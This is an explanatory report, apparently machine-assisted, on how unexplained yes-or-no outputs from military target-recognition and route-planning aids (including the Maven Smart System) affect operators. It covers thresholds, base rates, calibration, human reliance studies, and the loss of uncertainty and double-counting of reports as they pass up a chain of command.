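# Unexplained yes-or-no advice from target-recognition and route-planning systems in military decisions

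## What are these decision aids, and what do their users see?

Armed forces use software to help people find objects in sensor data, choose what to do about them and plan how to reach them. Such software is called a decision support system, which *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model-based platform that processes data to assist decision-makers. Two common kinds are automatic target recognition (ATR) software, which finds and labels possible military targets in radar, infrared, video or other sensor data, and route-planning agents, which propose paths or vehicle assignments for a mission, usually for a person to approve.

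At the extreme, some of these systems give users only an answer, such as "this object is a target" or "this route is recommended." Users can accept or reject the answer but have no reasons to examine. Many others also show a probability, a set of alternatives or the image that was labeled.

The operator is the person who first receives the output and acts on it or passes it on, such as a sonar specialist aboard a minehunter or an image analyst in a headquarters. A command level is one layer of the military hierarchy, such as the crew, the battalion or the corps. The combatant commands are near the top of the American hierarchy. Each runs operations for a region, such as the Middle East for Central Command, or for a function, such as transport.

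### From sensor data to a label

In the textbook *Automatic target recognition*, Schachter (2020) describes ATR as the processing of sensor data to locate and classify targets. Engineers sometimes write "aided" instead of "automatic" to stress that a person remains in the loop, and Schachter thinks "aided" fits most existing systems. He defines a target broadly as any object of military interest, including tanks, missile launchers, tunnels, muzzle flashes and commercial vehicles fitted with a gun. Labelling an object a "target" in this sense therefore does not establish that anyone may lawfully attack it.

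Target recognition starts with a detector, which scans the image for regions that deserve a closer look. One of the simplest detectors, which Schachter tested on infrared images, slides a small window across the image and subtracts the average brightness of the surroundings from the average brightness inside the window. A large positive result suggests something hot on cooler ground, perhaps a vehicle with its engine running. A cold vehicle on warm ground gives a negative result, so the detector misses it. Designers can catch both by ignoring the sign of the difference, but that version did worse on Schachter's test images, which held relatively few cold targets. Someone has to decide whether the detector should look for cold vehicles, and the operator's screen does not show that choice.

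To classify each region, the software then reduces it to a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and feeds the list to a classifier. Schachter wrote that nearly all ATRs used a feedforward neural network for this as of 2020. In such a network, the numbers pass in one direction through layers of simple arithmetic units. The final layer produces one number for each class the network has learned, and these numbers serve as probability estimates. A region might score 0.62 for tank, 0.30 for truck and 0.08 for background clutter.

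A classifier may only separate objects from clutter, or it may also tell tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, or even identify the particular model. Identifying the model is hardest because many military vehicles share a chassis or an upper structure. If the sensor captures only the shared part, no software can distinguish between the models that have it.

The ATR then issues a target report. According to Schachter, this generally includes, at a minimum, the object's position in the image, its latitude and longitude, the classes the software has assigned to it and their probabilities. Only parts of the report are sent on, because missions differ and data links have limited capacity. One popular message format, Cursor-on-Target, carries what, when and where. So a system that shows its user only the word "tank" has usually computed much more and dropped the rest before display. Often it has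 first compared the score with a decision threshold, the value above which it answers yes.

A target-recognition system typically draws a rectangle around the object on the screen, with a label and sometimes a score. *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents* (Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the defence company Raytheon, describes how people normally work with such systems. Sensors in space, in the air and on the ground collect more imagery than anyone could look through, so algorithms highlight possible targets. Human analysts then judge whether the evidence supports the label, and nominate the target or drop it.

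### From a map to a proposed route

A route planner starts from a map, which most designs divide into a grid. The patent *Incorporating aspect angle into route planners* describes the usual next step, in which the software assigns each cell a cost. This is a single number representing the drawbacks of crossing that cell for an aircraft or vehicle, and it can combine terrain, exposure to threats and weather. A search algorithm then looks for the path from start to goal with the lowest total cost.

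Suppose a route planner assigns 1 point to each cell of open ground and 20 to each cell within range of an enemy radar, then proposes the route with the lowest total. A direct route of ten cells, two of them within radar range, scores 8 + 40 = 48. A detour of sixteen open cells scores 16, so the planner proposes the detour. If the designer had assigned 3 points to each cell within radar range, the direct route would have scored 8 + 6 = 14, and the planner would have proposed it instead. The designer's choice of that one value determines the route, and a user who looks at the finished line cannot tell which value the planner used.

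The planner must also discard paths the vehicle cannot follow, even if they score well otherwise. An aircraft cannot turn more tightly than its speed allows, and no vehicle can go further than its fuel will take it. Many planners also repeat the calculation when conditions change, so the line on the map can move while the operator is looking at it.

Some agents choose the vehicle as well as the route. IMPACT, an American research prototype, let one operator direct a mixed group of air, ground and sea vehicles. Its overview, *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017), lists software that allocates vehicles, plans their routes and recommends courses of action. The operator calls a "play", such as air surveillance of a particular building, and the agent recommends a vehicle based on its estimated travel time and fills in the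 remaining details. In the simplest version of such an interface, the user sees a line on a map and approves or rejects it.

### A system that shows more

The Maven Smart System (MSS), the US military's main software platform for targeting, gives its users more than a one-word answer. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme to bring AI to military users, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, distinguishes MSS from Maven ATR, the recognition software that news reports tend to confuse with it. MSS displays Maven ATR's detections alongside many other feeds. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

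An MSS user sees a potential target inside a yellow box on live drone or satellite video, and can check the label the recognition software has given it. The user can then select the target and compare the aircraft or other weapons available to strike it by time, distance and fuel. An algorithm can also propose and rank these options. Large language models let analysts ask the system questions in ordinary English. Once a person has approved a strike, MSS can send the target data and fire orders to artillery units without anyone retyping them.

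This is much more than a yes or no, at least for the comparison of weapons, where the user can see the quantities that distinguish the options. The yellow box is closer to a bare yes or no. It shows the analyst where to look and what the software has called the object, but the analyst has to find the grounds for that label in the picture. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS, also notes that the system restricts data and shapes the interface according to each user's role and clearance. Two command levels can therefore see the same target displayed differently.

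### Why the inside can be closed to the user

Secrecy is the most obvious reason an operator may not know how a system produced its output. Militaries classify much of the design of their newest systems, so Wood and colleagues had to infer how some of them probably work. Commercial ownership has a similar effect. Stramandinoli and colleagues expected target-recognition algorithms to come from several vendors and some to be proprietary, so they looked for ways to explain an algorithm using only its inputs and outputs.

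Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that opacity depends on the user as well as the machine. An engineer may be able to follow a program that the artillery officer who relies on it lacks the training to understand. Training helps, but not much when the model is so large that even a competent engineer could not work through all its connections. Developers may also retrain a model every few weeks or months, so a review can be out of date before anyone finishes it.

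Wood and Rebera go further, claiming that systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle, to their developers as well as their users. They argue that training determines part of the program, not necessarily with a person overseeing it, so it may be that nobody knows which parts of the result came from the designers and which from statistical patterns in the data. This claim is more contestable, because a developer can read every number in a trained network and repeat every calculation. Developers lack an account of what the numbers mean, and how much of that account researchers can recover is an open question. Whether a system is opaque in principle makes little difference, though, to an operator with half a minute to spare.

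Older decision aids were easier to interpret. According to Wood and colleagues, the systems of the 1970s relied on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added specialist knowledge. The American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis, which entered service in the 1980s, contained expert systems, which are programs that apply "if this, then that" rules. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) note in *Beyond Targeting* that these programs let both systems engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched that mode on. If an expert system labels an aircraft as hostile, an engineer can find the rule responsible, but a neural network has no such rule. Its developers supply labelled examples, and training adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs fit them.

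However, Stramandinoli and colleagues count a rule-based system as interpretable when its developers have documented the rules and made them available to the person using it. Readable rules don't help a crew that has no access to them. The same applies to the grid-based route planners described above. Anyone with access to the cell costs could add them up and see why the planner chose one path over another, so if the user sees only a line, it is because nobody put the costs on the display. The designer of a neural target recogniser may have no comparable list of reasons to display.

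Opacity can also keep people from using a system that works. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), a case study of underwater mine hunting, reports that automatic target recognition (ATR) algorithms are hardly accepted in that field, even though they perform nearly as well as human experts. It attributes this to the algorithms' complexity, which makes their predictions hard for users to understand.

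### How far the aids had spread by late 2026

The 18th Airborne Corps first tried MSS in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. Most later accounts repeat a figure from Probasco's study, which found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using MSS matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison comes from exercises and measured efficiency, not how often the labels were right. Target recognition explains only part of the reduction in staff, since MSS also replaced much manual work. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts had previously spent about 97 per cent of their time just getting the data together.

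The Pentagon's first large Maven Smart System contract with Palantir, in May 2024, was worth $480 million and initially covered five combatant commands. A year later the department raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026). By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The system had about 20,000 users in 2025. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and, after the war with Iran began, more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

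Since 1 October 2026 the Marine Corps has offered MSS accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands it covers, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). Not all of these people work with target labels, because MSS also holds troop records and data on logistics and supplies. The total number of users therefore probably overstates how many receive ATR output.

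Other countries have comparable systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. These differ substantially, but all combine intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, usually about targets. China is experimenting with tactical and strategic decision aids. NATO allies already use MSS, and Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

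## What does an operator lose when the answer is only yes or no?

A decision threshold reduces a target recogniser's graded score to a yes or no. Suppose the threshold for "tank" is 0.60. A region that scores 0.62 and a region that scores 0.99 both produce a "yes", and the operator cannot tell them apart. Similarly, a region that scores 0.59 and an empty field that scores 0.01 both produce a "no".

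In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) built a simulated aid that makes the loss easy to calculate. The aid judged whether an image held more orange or more blue dots. For each image, it drew an evidence value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1.5 for orange images and −1.5 for blue ones. It answered "orange" if the value was above zero. Because the two curves overlap, the aid was right only 93% of the time.

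At an evidence value of x, the orange curve is e^(3x) times as high as the blue one. If both colours are equally common, a value of 2.14 therefore means a 99.8% chance that the image is orange, while 0.10 means only a 57% chance. A user who sees only the word "orange" has to treat both answers as 93% reliable.

### How often is a "yes" right?

The chance that a "yes" is right depends on three quantities. Two belong to the software: the hit rate H, which is the share of real targets it flags, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of non-targets it flags by mistake. The other is the base rate b, the share of targets among all the objects the software examines. The formula is:

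P(target, given "yes") = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

The top line counts the targets that the software flags, and the bottom line counts everything it flags.

If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are targets, a recogniser with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will flag 95 of the targets and 495 of the other 9,900 vehicles. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are right. Its maker could still truthfully call it 95% accurate, because it labels 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. Almost all of its "no" answers are right (9,405 of 9,410).

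Most of the flags are false because there are 99 non-targets for every target, so even a small error rate among the non-targets produces more flags than the targets do. If half of the vehicles were targets, the same recogniser would produce 4,750 true flags and 250 false ones, and a "yes" would be right 95% of the time. When an operator turns the sensor from an armoured column to a town full of civilian traffic, a "yes" becomes much less reliable but looks the same on the screen.

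Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F). Researchers separate the choice of threshold from the software's ability to tell targets from non-targets, which they call sensitivity and measure as d′ = z(H) − z(F). Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton designed four alarms with the same sensitivity, a d′ of about 2.32, but different thresholds. The table applies each alarm's hit and false-alarm rates to the 10,000 vehicles.

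| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Targets flagged | Targets missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 3% | 67 | 33 | 297 | 18% |
| 75% | 5% | 75 | 25 | 495 | 13% |
| 85% | 10% | 85 | 15 | 990 | 8% |
| 91% | 15% | 91 | 9 | 1,485 | 6% |

A "yes" at the strictest setting is three times as likely to be right as a "yes" at the loosest, although the software is equally good at telling targets from other objects at both settings. The strictest setting also misses more than three times as many targets. Which setting is better depends on how the harm of missing a missile launcher compares with the harm of flagging a bus by mistake, and an engineer cannot settle that alone. An operator who does not know the setting cannot tell which row of the table applies.

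The designer also can't just choose the threshold at which the software performs best by itself. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods which found that this setting did not give the best results for the operator and the software together. One likely reason is that an operator who checks every flag can remove false alarms but has little chance of recovering a target that the software never flagged.

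An operator who knows the aid's error rates can correct for them. A 1985 model by Robinson and Sorkin, which Bartlett and McCarley describe, treats the operator as a second detector who looks at the same scene and demands more or less evidence before calling an object a target, depending on the aid's answer. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the ideal amount of evidence to demand is the chance that the object is not a target, given that answer, divided by the chance that it is.

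In the vehicle example, the operator should agree with a "yes" only if what is visible in the picture is at least 495/95, or about five, times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target. To call the vehicle a target without any aid, the operator would need a ratio of 99, and after a "no", 1,881. The calculation assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's, which is doubtful if both rely on the same blurred image. In the experiments that Bartlett and McCarley review, people adjusted in the right direction, but by less than was optimal under the model.

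### What else is missing from the answer?

The operator doesn't see cases that fall just below the threshold. A vehicle that scores 0.59 in three successive frames probably deserves another look, but the operator sees the same empty screen as for bare ground. Displaying the scores, or adding a second, lower threshold for "possible target", would let the operator tell the two apart.

The operator also loses the rival labels. In the example from the previous section, a region scored 0.62 for tank, 0.30 for truck and 0.08 for clutter. An operator who sees only "tank" doesn't know that a truck is the main alternative, or to look for the features that separate the two. Which label came second can matter more than the winning score, because firing at an ambulance mistaken for a tank kills the people inside, whereas firing at a rock wastes a missile.

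The operator also loses information about image quality. A clear side view and a smudge a few pixels wide can both produce a yes, and an operator who knew that the answer came from a smudge might ask for another pass of the drone. In *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, Monfort (2017) found that how reliable an aid had to be before it helped people find and identify vehicles depended on the range of the targets, on whether the aid tended to miss vehicles or raise false alarms, and on whether people had to find a vehicle or name its type. Earlier reviews of many kinds of task had put that minimum at about 70% reliability.

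These conditions affected people's performance much more than their ratings of trust and workload. Monfort suggests participants may not have noticed how their performance was changing. If so, an army cannot count on operators to notice when an aid has stopped helping them.

Finally, a yes-or-no answer gives no sign that the scene is unlike anything in the software's training data. A recogniser trained on desert images, for example, will still answer "yes" or "no" in snow. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) note in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* that current classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing environments that a training set cannot fully represent.

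### How do people use such answers?

The best-known experiments on this question used photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma. Dzindolet and her colleagues showed students about 200 slides, each for three quarters of a second. About half contained one soldier in some degree of camouflage. The researchers told the students that a "contrast detector" had scanned each photograph for signs of a human being. After each slide, the screen showed the detector's answer, either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The students then took as long as they liked to decide whether a soldier had been there, and rated their confidence. They were told that missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there were equally serious errors.

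The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the students learned its reliability near the start. Students were wrong 27% of the time when the detector was wrong, which Dzindolet and colleagues used as their measure of over-reliance, and 13% of the time when it was right, their measure of under-reliance. Over-reliance was higher than under-reliance at all three levels of reliability. Students with the 60% detector did not discount it more than those with the 90% detector.

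The number of errors depends on both these rates and how often the detector is wrong. If the same rates applied to every group, a student with the 90% detector would have made about 5 errors on the 20 slides where it was wrong and about 23 on the 180 where it was right. A student with the 60% detector would have made about 22 errors where it was wrong and 16 where it was right. The slides were hard, so students would have made some of these errors without any aid. But these estimates suggest that with a good aid, most of the remaining mistakes may come from rejecting correct answers, even among people who give its advice too much weight.

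In a second set of experiments, the students gave their own answers before they saw the detector's. After 200 slides, some learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The researchers then offered each student 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision on ten randomly chosen slides, and let the student choose whether to count their own decisions or the detector's. Of those who had learned that the detector made far fewer errors than they did, 81% still chose their own decisions. In 1999, Moes and colleagues had similarly found that 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

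Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, because an answer that arrives before people have decided can replace their own search. That is plausible, but the experiments also set different tasks. One asked for 200 separate judgements, and the other for a single choice about whose judgements to use. Some students gave reasons for that choice that had little to do with accuracy. One wrote that it seemed fairer for the coupons to depend on personal performance. The same operator could therefore show both results, accepting a wrong flag during a shift and later voting to switch the system off.

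Expectations also matter. Before starting, students predicted that a human helper would make about 46 errors in 200 slides and the detector only about 14. Few real aids could be that accurate. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three follow-up studies using the same kind of slides. Students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. That explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve trust.

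This result suggests that explanations alone may not fix the problem. Knowing why an aid errs does not show how often it errs, yet the students behaved as though it did. The explanation covered the aid's weaknesses in general, so the result does not show whether giving reasons for each answer would work better. Researchers have tested that with agents that show their reasoning.

The alarms in the table above produced another kind of insensitivity. Zuniga and colleagues had 60 students steer a simulated mining drill while an alarm signalled when to check a cart in a hidden window. The students responded to about 97% of the alarms, whichever threshold the alarm used. They checked more often when it sounded more often, but false alarms did not lead them to ignore it. This was sensible in the game, because a needless check interrupted drilling only for a moment and a full cart earned a large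 bonus. A target flag that means "look here" is similar. The finding does not apply to a flag that means "shoot", where a false alarm can do serious harm.

Most of these participants were students with little at stake. Dzindolet and colleagues expected soldiers in combat to tend to rely on the aid too little, because people who care about the outcome make the effort to decide for themselves. They cite interviews with Gulf War soldiers who had switched off their automated systems. However, they also expected fatigue and a heavy workload, both common in combat, to increase reliance on the aid. In a 1993 study they cite by Parasuraman and colleagues, people relied too much on an automated monitor when they had two other tasks to do by hand, but not when monitoring was their only job.

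### Aids that tell friend from foe

Combat-identification systems are the military aids closest to a pure yes-or-no answer. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) describes two that send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target. If the target replies, it is a friend. If it doesn't, it could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose equipment is broken or missing, and the soldier sees the same thing in each case. A missing reply is much more likely to mean an enemy in a place with no civilians and few friendly units.

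Kogler's thesis, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements*, tested a rifle-mounted aid at 100% and 60% reliability at different levels of visibility. Reliability had a large effect on how many friendly targets participants engaged, which is the mistake such aids are meant to prevent, and the size of that effect depended on visibility. Reliability had no significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed. Using the aid did not slow them down in practice.

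Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is may not be enough to change how they use it. The Fort Sill students knew their detector's accuracy from the start and did not adjust to it. Repeated evidence seems to work better than a figure in a briefing. In a follow-up that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students became less likely to reject the detector when they saw, after every slide or in a final tally, that it was outperforming them. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a 1995 study by Bliss and colleagues, in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness made people less likely to ignore it after false alarms.

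*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three experiments by Canadian military researchers on reliability and trust in combat identification. Users' trust did not always match the system's actual reliability, but it guided how they used the system. In the third experiment, the researchers showed reliability information on the display as a graphic that degraded. Participants became better at telling friends from enemies. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when this information was part of the main display than when it was separate. This suggests that soldiers can use reliability information if they see it at the moment of decision, in a form that needs no arithmetic.

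### Would a confidence score be enough?

A confidence score attached to each answer restores some of the information that the threshold removed. In theory the gain is large. If a person and an aid judge the same scene independently, and the person weights the two judgements ideally, their joint sensitivity (d′) is √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²). A person with a sensitivity of 2 and an aid with a sensitivity of 3 would together reach about 3.6.

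Bartlett and McCarley tested whether people come near this. Participants, mostly students, judged whether speckled images were mainly orange or blue, both with and without the 93%-reliable aid, in either order. Two groups of 36 used the aid. One saw its answer with a number for the strength of the evidence, such as "Orange 2.14", and the other saw only the colour. The aid improved sensitivity by 0.48 in the group with the numbers and by 0.55 in the group without them, a negligible difference. A third group, which saw the numbers and also earned points for correct answers, improved by 0.58.

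All three groups' sensitivity (d′) was about 1 point below the ideal. Participants using the aid were right about 90% of the time and would have done better to copy it on every image. Their sensitivity was close to that of someone who follows the aid 93% of the time and otherwise relies on their own judgment, although their pattern of answers did not fit that rule in detail.

The number may have failed because it was hard to use. Participants knew that a higher rating meant a more reliable answer, but nobody told them that 0.10 was little better than a coin toss and 2.14 nearly certain. A percentage might have worked better. Bartlett and McCarley list several earlier studies in which graded advice helped. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz used an alarm with four levels of urgency in 1988, and St. John and Manes used a search aid that ranked possible target locations on five levels in 2002.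 Other experiments found no benefit. A ranking of locations shows people where to look first, which a score on a single image can't do. Graded highlighting may therefore be most useful to an analyst with a large image and little time.

People can also misjudge advice that comes with a percentage. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, Spain (2009) had 115 people look for hidden enemy targets in simulated radar images. Some had no aid, and the rest had an imperfect one that gave its confidence as 75%, 50% or 25%. This rating influenced how far people trusted and followed the advice, especially when the image was poor. They raised more false alarms when the rating was higher, and when the researchers presented the aid as an expert system instead of a novice. When the rating was low, their trust was often misplaced. Spain concludes that they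 did not work through what the ratings implied. If an answer has a 25% chance of being right and there are only two possible answers, the other has a 75% chance, but few people read a low score that way.

Gardony and colleagues tested graded displays on active-duty American soldiers in virtual reality. A figure in friendly, enemy or blended camouflage walked towards the soldier along a city street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to decide which side the figure was on while also watching the windows for civilians. In one condition, a plain box surrounded the figure but did not indicate its side. In the others, the box came with a threat estimate, shown as either a filling bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate updated ten times a second and grew more accurate as the figure approached.

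The analysis of 29 soldiers found little evidence that the displays changed the overall error rate, but they may have changed which errors the soldiers made. When the camouflage was unmixed, soldiers were normally cautious about answering "enemy", and so were seldom wrong when they did. For distant figures, that caution disappeared with both graded displays. An estimated 18% of "enemy" answers were wrong with the plain box and 33% with the ten dots. The ranges around these two percentages overlap, so the size of the change is uncertain. A programming error also delayed the distant figures by about a second. The apparent increase is still worrying, because the soldiers relied on the displayed estimate when they could see least, which was also when it was least accurate.

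### When the score itself is misleading

Everything so far assumes that the recogniser's scores are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.80 are right. Engineers can check this against labelled test images, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the test.

A change in the base rate is enough to make a confidence score misleading. Suppose half of the objects in the test were targets, and answers with a score of 0.95 were right 95% of the time. The test started from even odds, and that score raises them to 19 to 1. In the earlier example, with 99 non-targets for every target, the odds become 19 to 99, and answers with the same score are right only 16% of the time, even though the individual images have not changed. Designers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but in a war they may not know it.

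A classifier can also give a high probability to an object unlike anything in its training data. Many classifiers turn their raw outputs into probabilities with a function called softmax, which makes the probabilities for all known classes add up to 1. An object outside those classes, such as a combine harvester, still has to go into one of them. If the raw outputs are 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for clutter, softmax gives tank a probability of about 94%. Outputs of −6, −9 and −10 give the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. An object that strongly resembles a tank can therefore get the same 94% as one that resembles nothing in the training data but is slightly more like a tank than a truck.

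A designer can add an answer such as "unfamiliar" for these cases. Gardony and colleagues mention that an estimate of the software's lack of knowledge can be used to withhold the label when the estimate is high, or can be shown to the user. Either is better than a confident wrong label, but the estimate also needs testing on the kinds of scene missing from the training data. Withholding the label also adds another threshold that someone has to set.

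People's trust in an aid can also be calibrated, which Spain uses to mean that it matches the aid's real accuracy. To stay calibrated, trust has to change whenever the accuracy does. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) makes this point about decisions under time pressure and uncertainty. In the 1993 monitoring study, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people kept a proper watch on an automated monitor when its reliability switched between 87.5% and 56.25% every ten minutes. People whose monitor stayed at one level became complacent, even when that level was 56.25%.

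People can adjust in this way only if they find out when the aid was wrong. Bartlett and McCarley's participants saw "Correct!" or "Incorrect!" after every image, but an analyst who reports a flagged vehicle to another headquarters may never learn what it was.

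## What happens to an unexplained answer as it passes up the chain of command?

Suppose the region that scored 0.62 for tank and 0.30 for truck in the earlier example comes from drone video. The tank score passes the threshold of 0.60, so a box labelled "tank" appears on the operator's screen. She looks at the picture for a few seconds, sees nothing that rules out a tank, and reports one at that position. Her message goes to an intelligence cell, the staff who combine reports from many units into one account of the enemy. An analyst there adds a tank to the shared map, beside two others, and concludes that a platoon is waiting at the crossroads. The commander reads "Confirmed enemy armour at crossroads" and has to decide whether to strike.

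| Step | What drops out | What a person adds |
|---|---|---|
| Software to operator | The score, the rival label "truck", the threshold, the model version | Nothing yet |
| Operator to intelligence cell | The image, and how briefly she looked at it | Her endorsement |
| Intelligence cell to commander | The software's part in the report, and any doubt about the other two tanks | An interpretation (a platoon) and the word "confirmed" |

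Everyone in this example did their job as usual. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system by role. In its military scenario, analysts operate the system, and the mission commander decides based on what the analysts pass on, which may be everything or only a summary. Commanders need summaries because they cannot look at every frame. But a summary can convey more certainty than the evidence supports, in at least four ways.

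### Doubt is rounded away

The best-known precedent, which involved no AI, is the US intelligence agencies' joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that parts of the estimate suffered from "layering", meaning that analysts had built assessments on earlier judgements without carrying forward the doubts about them (the report's fourth conclusion, reproduced by OnTheIssues). At a press conference that Fox News transcribed, the committee accepted that analysts have to build on earlier judgements, but it objected to leaving out the doubts.

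John McLaughlin of the CIA admitted in a PBS report that the agencies had published the summary at the front without enough caveats. The full text set out those doubts and the dissents in much more detail, but apparently not everyone had read it.

Suppose an operator is 80% sure that a vehicle is a tank. An analyst is 80% sure that, if it is a tank, it belongs to a platoon, and the commander's staff are 80% sure that, if it does, the platoon is about to attack. The chance that all three judgements are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, but if each level treats the previous judgement as a fact, the commander is told 80%.

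Language models can also leave out doubt when they relay information, which matters because Maven's users can already ask them questions. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) evaluated a relay in which software interviewed a sender, extracted the content and answered the recipient's questions. Each step lost or distorted information. The answers also presented stated facts, reasonable inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

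The report may also become less reliable as it moves up the chain. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves that when a chain only relays a yes or no, and each handover multiplies the report's bias (the margin by which it is more often right than wrong) by a factor γ below 1, L handovers multiply it by γ^L. A report that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% has a margin of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, three handovers reduce the margin to 0.58, so the report is right only 79% of the time. An extra level helps only if it adds evidence, for example by checking another image.

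### One source is counted several times

Suppose 10% of the vehicles in an area are targets, and the recogniser has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Before any report, the odds that a given vehicle is a target are 1 to 9. A "yes" is nine times as likely for a target as for a non-target, so it raises the odds to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%.

The operator reports the vehicle. A neighbouring unit notices the new symbol on the shared map and mentions it in its own report, and a liaison officer passes on both. If the intelligence cell treats these messages as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by nine for each one.

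| Messages received | Odds the cell calculates | Probability the cell calculates | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 81 to 1 | About 99% | 50% |

The true figure stays at 50% because the recogniser examined the vehicle only once.

If a second sensor has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, a "yes" from it does justify a probability of 90%, while a "no" returns the probability to 10%. Copies of the first report could not provide that correction. More levels of review can therefore reduce error if some of them add new evidence.

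*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Braines and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which software watching a marketplace through security cameras detects what looks like violence. Nearby microphones have picked up rhythmic chanting, and someone who knows the region recognises a harmless ritual dance.

Most real pairs of reports fall somewhere between a copy and an independent observation. Two passes by the same drone, using the same recogniser, may repeat a mistake. Let ρ be the correlation between the two answers, both among targets and among non-targets. The chance of two "yes" answers is then 0.81 + 0.09ρ for a target and 0.01 + 0.09ρ for a non-target. With ρ = 0.5, two "yes" answers give a probability of about 63% that the vehicle is a target, which is closer to the 50% for a copy than to the 90% for an independent sensor.

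Engineers who combine sensor data call this problem "data incest" or "rumour propagation", according to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019). It can arise without anyone forwarding a message. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that streams of measurements may be correlated because they use the same map or starting estimate. *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) describes how two trackers that share a starting estimate count it twice when they merge their results. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) marks the formula for this naive kind of merging as wrong.

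Engineers can combine numerical estimates, such as estimates of a vehicle's position, using a cautious rule called covariance intersection. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates the need for it with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent halves the variance to 0.5, which overstates the precision if they are copies of the same estimate. Covariance intersection keeps the variance at 1 in this example, which is right for copies but wastes information if the estimates are independent.

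Counting each source once can also make an estimate less accurate. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave language models 2,976 puzzles in which two sources each made three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. In 744 of them, the reports from each source had independent errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction to count each source once in all 744, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. Three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as three pieces of evidence in those puzzles, because they were not exact copies of a single report. An intelligence cell therefore needs to know how two reports depend on each other, as well as where each came from.

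Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that some platforms flood the data stream with a single sensor's output from one area, which leads both commanders and computers to give that source too much weight.

### Each approver assumes that another has checked

If one inspector finds 70% of defects, two equally good inspectors working independently should find 91%, and three should find 97.3%. Cymek (2024) uses these figures in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* to show what repeated checks can achieve in theory, then tests how people behave in practice.

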